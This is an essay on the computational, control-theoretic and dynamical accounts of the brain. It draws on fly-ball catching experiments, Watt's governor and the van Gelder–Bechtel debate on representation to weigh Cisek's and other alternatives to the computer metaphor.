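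In 1992 Barrie Frost and a colleague found cells in the pigeon's brain that began to respond at about the same time before a simulated ball would have hit the bird, however large or fast the ball was. An ecological psychologist can say that these cells pick up tau, and a computationalist can say that they compute it. To decide between the theories, researchers would have to find out whether the pigeon's brain first estimates the ball's distance and speed. If it does, it uses intermediate representations that Gibson thought unnecessary. If the ball's growing image is enough, Gibson was right that the information is already in the light, although the cells would still be turning an input into an output.

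## Control and dynamics as alternatives to computation

When a pigeon sees a ball coming and flies off, the ball's image stops growing because the bird's action has changed what its eyes take in. Cisek thinks the computer metaphor, even in its most general form, leaves out this half of the loop, from output back to input. He has argued since 1999 that processing information is only a means to controlling behaviour.

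### Acting to get the right input

A control system acts to keep its own input in a desired state. Cisek, in the collection by Kelty-Stephen and colleagues, argues that the brain works this way, producing motor output that results in the proper sensory input, rather than taking in sensory input and producing the proper motor output.

The word "proper" means something different in each case. For a program that labels pictures, the proper output is the correct label, as decided by the people who assembled its training pictures. For an animal, the proper input is whatever goes with staying alive, such as signs of being fed, warm and safe. Animals can bring about such input because the world responds to their actions in regular ways. For example, eating certain things relieves hunger, and running away from a predator often leads to escape. Evolution or learning can find the actions that fit these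 regularities.

This contrast depends more on whether a system is alive than on whether it is a control system. A thermostat is a control system, but its owner chooses the temperature. Cisek must therefore also claim that animals have goals of their own, and someone who thinks the brain is a computer could accept that too.

Treating behaviour as control does change how researchers should study it. The psychologist William Powers, one of the predecessors Cisek names, argued in 1973 that behaviour is the control of perception. Suppose someone uses a handle to keep a cursor on a mark while a computer secretly pushes the cursor. When the computer pushes it 3 centimetres to the right, a skilled person moves the handle 3 centimetres to the left, and the cursor hardly moves. A researcher looking for a function from what the person sees to what the hand does would find very little, because the hand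 moves a lot while the view barely changes. Powers's test is to disturb some quantity and see whether the person's actions cancel the disturbance. If they do, the person is probably controlling that quantity.

### Catching a fly ball

Cisek's main example is a baseball outfielder, who has to run to where a high ball will land. Wilson and Golonka (2013), in *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is*, describe the standard explanation, in which the fielder sees the ball's initial direction, speed and angle, simulates its flight internally, runs to the predicted landing point and waits. Cisek points out that the fielder would have to work out the ball's position from eye and head positions and depth cues, then extend its path using knowledge of gravity and wind, and that errors could enter at every step.

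In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman showed that a fielder could catch a ball without predicting where it would land. The fielder needs to watch only the tangent of the angle at which they look up, which is the ball's height above their eyes divided by its horizontal distance from them.

Suppose someone hits a ball at eye height from 40 metres away, and it stays up for 4 seconds. With gravity at 10 metres per second squared and no air resistance, the ball is 15 metres up after one second, 20 after two and 15 after three. The table gives the tangent for a fielder who stands still.

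| Where the ball will land | After 1 second | After 2 seconds | After 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the fielder | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 10 metres in front | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 10 metres behind | 0.55 | 1.33 | 6.00 |

If the tangent rises at a steady rate, the fielder is in the right place. If the rise is slowing down, the fielder should run forward, and if it is speeding up, the fielder should run back. A fielder who runs to keep the rise steady will arrive when the ball does. Wang, McBeath and Sugar (2015) compare the sight of the ball to an elevator rising at a constant speed. Cisek's summary, that the fielder keeps their gaze steady, is too simple, because in the first row the fielder's gaze climbs to 56 degrees in three seconds.

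McLeod and Dienes (1996) filmed people catching balls and found that they ran so that the tangent of their angle of gaze to the ball rose steadily. On 74 per cent of catches, the fielder had started running in the correct direction within 840 milliseconds. But a fielder who predicted the landing point could take a similar path.

In 2009 Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren tested a case in which the theories make different predictions. Twelve college baseball and softball players wore headsets and ran after virtual balls in a space about 12 metres square. In mid-flight, the researchers changed the vertical motion of some balls so that they followed physically impossible paths. A player who had predicted the landing point from the early part of the flight would not have allowed for the change. The players adjusted their running as the steady-rise rule predicts. The results also contradicted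 a rival rule, in which fielders run so that the ball's image follows a straight line. Warren concluded that fielders don't need "a lot of heavy computation in their heads", according to Brown University (2010).

Other researchers had suggested that fielders look at the ball early, predict where it will land and run there, as Willie Mays seemed to do in the 1954 World Series when he turned his back on the ball, ran to the fence and caught it over his shoulder. *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running* describes an experiment in which people wearing eye trackers watched the ball until just before they caught it or gave up. This result counts against a single early prediction, but one would also expect it if people kept revising their predictions.

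Fielders also need to know whether they can reach the ball at all, which the steady-rise rule leaves out. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017) concluded in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach* that people do not use the rule to judge this. A fielder who stops chasing a ball they can't reach must be relying on something else, such as a sense of how fast they can run.

### Fielders who expect gravity

*The predictive outfielder* (Aguado and López-Moliner, 2025) tests the idea that fielders predict continuously. A simulated fielder keeps estimating how long the ball will stay up and where it will land, and a simple controller turns the estimates into running speeds. At the start of the flight, the fielder estimates the time remaining as 2sγ̇/(gθ), where s is the ball's real width, θ is the angle it takes up in the fielder's view, γ̇ is how fast the line of sight is rising, and g is gravity. For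 example, a soccer ball 22 centimetres wide and 40 metres away takes up 0.0055 radians. If the line of sight rises at 0.43 radians a second, the ball will be in the air for about 3.5 seconds.

A fielder needs some idea of gravity to use this formula, but not to follow the steady-rise rule. So Aguado and López-Moliner had volunteers run after virtual soccer balls under normal gravity and under gravity 10 per cent stronger or weaker. If a volunteer assumed normal gravity when it was 10 per cent stronger, the formula would overestimate the flight time by 10 per cent.

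Under the stronger gravity, the steady-rise rule predicted that people would move further towards the ball, but they moved further away from it, as they would if they overestimated the time left. The predictive model reproduced these paths, and the rival model could not, even with extra adjustable parameters. The predictive model fit best with a weight of 0.19 on Earth's gravity and 0.81 on the gravity people were seeing. Under normal gravity the two models predict almost the same paths, so the 2009 experiment could not have distinguished them.

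The predictive formula may not be quite right. The balls landed only 3 metres from where the 11 volunteers in the analysis had started, and each ball vanished for the last tenth of its flight. The volunteers' judgments of when the ball would arrive suggested a weight for Earth's gravity nearer 0.5. Changing the ball's size, which is also in the formula, had little effect on the volunteers' paths. Still, it is hard to explain the effect of gravity with a rule that leaves gravity out.

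This result partly fits Cisek's view. The simulated fielder is still a control system, because its running and what it sees affect each other, and Cisek approves of theories in which a brain anticipates trouble and acts early. The result fits less well with his claim that catching the ball is far easier to explain as a whole than in parts, because the model first estimates a time and a place, the kind of intermediate quantities that the steady-rise rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

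### Watt's governor

The philosopher Tim van Gelder rejected intermediate calculations more completely. In 1995, in a paper called "What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?", he compared two ways of keeping a steam engine at a constant speed when its load changes. Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, sets out both. A computing governor might work like this:

1. Measure the speed of the flywheel, the engine's heavy main wheel.
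2. Compare it with the desired speed.
3. If they match, go back to step 1. Otherwise, measure the steam pressure, calculate how much it needs to change, and calculate how far to move the steam valve.
4. Move the valve and go back to step 1.

The governor that James Watt used has no such steps. The flywheel turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a metal ball. As the spindle turns faster, the arms swing outwards and upwards. A linkage then partly closes the valve, and the engine slows down. When the engine runs too slowly, the arms drop and the valve opens.

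At a steady speed, the angle between each arm and the vertical satisfies cos θ = g/(ω²l), where ω is the spindle's speed in radians per second and l is the arm's length. With half-metre arms, the angle is about 60 degrees at 60 turns a minute and about 44 degrees at 50. But if the load suddenly increases, the speed, the angle and the valve all change at once, and each affects the others. Van Gelder proposed that thinking might work like this, and so be best described as a dynamical system, a set of equations for how quantities change together over continuous time.

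A steam engine doesn't think, so the proposal needs evidence from people. In one well-known case, a person wags both index fingers in parallel, like windscreen wipers, and gradually speeds up until the fingers suddenly switch to moving in mirror image. In 1985 Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz described this with one equation, dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ, where φ is how far one finger's cycle is ahead of the other's. Parallel movement, in which the fingers are half a cycle apart, is stable only while b/a is above 1/4. If b/a falls as the fingers speed up, the equation predicts the switch, and it includes no step at which the person decides to change.

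Esther Thelen, Linda Smith and colleagues applied the approach to a problem closer to thought. Infants who have repeatedly found a toy under one lid often keep reaching for that lid after watching someone hide the toy under another. The psychologist Jean Piaget had explained this as a gap in what infants know about objects. Thelen's group explained it by the influence of earlier reaches, which can outlast the memory of where the toy went. When researchers stood 8- and 10-month-olds up before hiding the toy in the new place, the infants searched correctly. This is easier to explain if the mistake depends on the state of the body as well as on missing knowledge. The result doesn't rule out representations, since the infants still have to remember where they saw the toy go.

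### Does the governor represent speed?

Van Gelder thought that the governor works without representations, so the mind might too. He considered the objection that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed, and gave four reasons to reject it, each of which Bechtel answers.

| Van Gelder's reason | Bechtel's reply |
|---|---|
| Standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. | They say that the arms rise with the engine's speed and that the valve moves with the arms, so the angle does stand in for the speed. |
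| A correlation between angle and speed is not enough to make one represent the other. | True, but something also uses the angle. Watt built the device so that the valve could respond to it. |
| The two do not even correlate properly, because the arms lag behind whenever the speed changes. | Representations can be late or wrong. |
| The angle and the speed continually determine each other, which is too subtle a relationship for representation. | A thing can stand in for something that it also helps to change. |

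Bechtel has the stronger argument. The flywheel's speed can't move the valve directly, so explaining what the arms do means saying that they make the speed available in a form that can. If the hinges rust and the arms stick at 60 degrees, they misrepresent the engine's speed, much as a stuck fuel gauge misrepresents the level in the tank, and the valve stays where it is when the speed changes. On Maley's definition, the governor might be an analog computer, because one magnitude (arm angle) represents another (speed) and the valve responds to the angle.

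A dynamicist can reply that if even a steam engine contains representations, finding them in a brain is no great discovery. Bechtel partly agrees. He suggests that van Gelder's real objection may be to representations that are more like words and diagrams, and he thinks dynamicists are right to ask whether a particular behaviour needs them.

### Doing the right thing too late

Van Gelder's followers also object that computational theories ignore time, and an example from control shows why time can matter. Suppose an engine has been running 10 turns a minute too fast, and once a second a device corrects its speed by 1.5 times the measured error. If each measurement is current, the errors go 10, −5, 2.5, −1.25 and soon disappear. If each measurement is a second old, they go 10, −5, −20, −12.5, 17.5, 36.25 and keep growing. The device does the same arithmetic in the same order both times, so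 only the delay explains the difference.

People also take time to move in response to what they see. Kistemaker, Faber and Beek (2009), in *Catching fly balls*, point out that studies of the steady-rise rule had ignored this delay and the time a fielder needs to speed up. A theory of catching that specified only the order of the steps would be incomplete.

This doesn't show that the brain is not computing. As Miłkowski pointed out, physical computers also run in real time, and the engineers who program them have to allow for it. The cruise control in a modern car is usually a computing governor much like the one van Gelder imagined as a contrast to Watt's. Many times a second, it measures the speed, compares it with the driver's setting and calculates a correction. So a control system can work by computing, and you couldn't tell from the car's behaviour alone whether its cruise control does.

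### The governor as a metaphor

Eliasmith (2003) argues in *Moving Beyond Metaphors* that the dynamical approach depends on a metaphor as much as the computational and connectionist approaches do. Some researchers compared the mind to a computer, connectionists compared it to the brain, and van Gelder compared it to Watt's governor. Each metaphor suggested useful ideas and also restricted them. Eliasmith compares this with the debate among physicists over whether light was like a wave or a stream of particles. Both comparisons turned out to capture only part of light's behaviour.

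More specifically, Eliasmith criticizes the kind of control theory that the governor illustrates. In the 1940s, engineers described a control system only by its inputs and outputs. Their methods handled one variable at a time and left out noise. The cyberneticists, who hoped to explain living things in the same way, inherited these limits. Around 1960, engineers such as Rudolf Kalman began to include a system's internal states in their equations. Psychologists had started to study the mind's internal workings a few years earlier, but Eliasmith argues that they overlooked the new control theory because they took the mind to be a computer.

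In its simplest form the new description is dx/dt = Ax + Bu, where u is the input, x is the internal state, and A and B determine how the state changes. In a circuit that holds the eyes in position, for example, x could be the position and u the command to move. If A is 0 and B is 1, a command of 20 degrees a second lasting half a second takes x to 10 degrees, and it stays there after the command ends. If A is −0.1, the eyes drift back by about a degree in the next second. The state x changes continuously, as van Gelder wanted, but it also represents the eyes' position. Eliasmith's theory also describes how groups of nerve cells could represent such states and compute with them, and he later used this approach to build Spaun.

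Calling the governor a metaphor does not refute van Gelder, who could reply that his claim about differential equations is literal. But dynamicists will probably need internal states to explain anything as complicated as a brain, and internal states make it hard to avoid the questions about representation that the governor was supposed to remove.

### Cascades, beads and antennas

Cisek's control system is one of eight proposals in the 2022 collection. Kelty-Stephen and Mangalam propose the cascade, a process in which small-scale events build into large-scale patterns, which then constrain the small-scale events. They take the idea from Turing. In 1950 he compared an idea that sets off many others in a lively mind to a neutron that sets off a chain reaction in a nuclear pile. In 1952 he explained how random chemical disturbances could grow into the patterns on an animal's body.

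Kelty-Stephen and Mangalam's main evidence is neuronal avalanches, bursts of activity that spread from cell to cell. In 2003 John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz recorded them in slices of rat cortex and found that the probability of a burst was roughly proportional to its size to the power −1.5, so a burst four times as large was about one-eighth as likely. Kelty-Stephen and Mangalam add that such patterns in brain activity and body movement help predict people's thinking and perception, though they acknowledge that this could be coincidence.

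Avalanches are less of an alternative to the computer metaphor than they appear. Woodrow Shew and colleagues, whom Kelty-Stephen and Mangalam cite, found that networks with avalanches had the greatest capacity to carry information. Kelty-Stephen and Mangalam themselves suggest that a cascade might sometimes produce a computation. Their claim is about what gives rise to computing in people, and an engineer could accept it.

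Benjamin De Bari and James Dixon compare the mind and brain to a dissipative structure, a pattern that lasts only while energy flows through it, such as a whirlpool in draining water. In 2015 Dixon, with Dilip Kondepudi and Bruce Kay, described metal beads in oil that joined into a branching tree when the researchers applied a high voltage. The tree wriggled like a worm and moved to places where it drew more current, which held it together. This behavior looks like seeking, but no program directs it. It is still very far from remembering a telephone number, and the experiment doesn't suggest how a structure like this could do that.

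Vicente Raja proposes that the brain works by resonance, the process by which a swing pushed at its natural rhythm goes higher. The brain's activity comes to follow patterns already present in the light or sound reaching a moving animal, such as tau, which indicates the time until contact. The pigeon cells that respond at a fixed time before a collision fit this idea and the computational account equally well, so Raja's proposal needs a prediction that differs from the computational account's.

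The other proposals vary even more. Luis Favela wants to study the brain as a complex system of interacting parts, using mathematics that applies to very different materials. Fred Keijzer wants to start from biology and the idea that nervous systems first evolved to coordinate contractions across the bodies of early animals. Jeffrey Wagman and Brandon Thomas compare the brain to a fractal antenna, whose shape repeats at many sizes. Fred Hasselman keeps the word "computation" but applies it to the processes by which living things maintain their own structure.

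The eight groups agree that the computer metaphor has limits, but disagree on what should replace it and even on whether to give up computation. The evidence for each proposal therefore can't be added up into a case for a common alternative, though this doesn't count against any single proposal. Even control does not satisfy every critic, since Brette's 2026 objection to engineering concepts applies to it too. Cisek's appeal to an animal's own survival answers part of that objection, because survival is a goal that needs no designer.

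### Whether the dispute is about truth

Cisek concedes that a control system is a special kind of input-output system, one whose input depends on its output, so he can't reject the input-output description as false. He thinks it is too general to guide research, and that the narrower description leaves fewer theories to search through. He doubts that anyone would deny that the brain controls behaviour, but says it is controversial that accepting this "changes everything".

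Cisek would also change how researchers divide up the brain. Evolution favours animals that happen to survive rather than solving a list of problems, and every variation has to modify the way an ancestor's body developed. A brain is therefore unlikely to contain a new part that appeared, complete with its connections, to do one job such as recognising objects. He would look instead for old control loops that evolution has copied and specialised, some nested inside others.

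In 2005 Paul Cisek and John Kalaska published an experiment that fits the idea that the brain prepares several actions while choosing between them. They showed monkeys two places they might have to reach for, and only later signalled which was correct. In a brain region that prepares movements, cells for both directions were active before the signal, and afterwards only those for the correct one stayed active. If the brain decided before it planned, it should have prepared only one movement. But Cisek and Kalaska found this by matching each cell's activity to a direction, the same method used by researchers who look for neural representations.

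Research on catching has gained from both approaches. The idea of controlling a visual quantity led to a simple rule that predicted how people run, and the idea of prediction led to the gravity experiment, which revealed something the rule did not account for. Mitchell argued in *Theories of structure versus theories of change* that a full account of thinking will need both computational and dynamical ideas. She saw the task as explaining how structures that process information can emerge in a dynamical system.

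Some of the dispute is still about facts, such as whether a fielder's brain estimates where the ball will land, and experiments with altered gravity can help to settle that. Other questions concern behaviour that nothing in view could guide, such as long-range planning, which Bechtel mentions. Powers thought that high-level control loops set the goals of lower ones, so that wanting to catch a train, for example, sets the goal of walking faster. But to know whether you are late, you have to compare the time with a departure time you remember, and a control theorist has to explain where that memory comes from and how it enters the loop.
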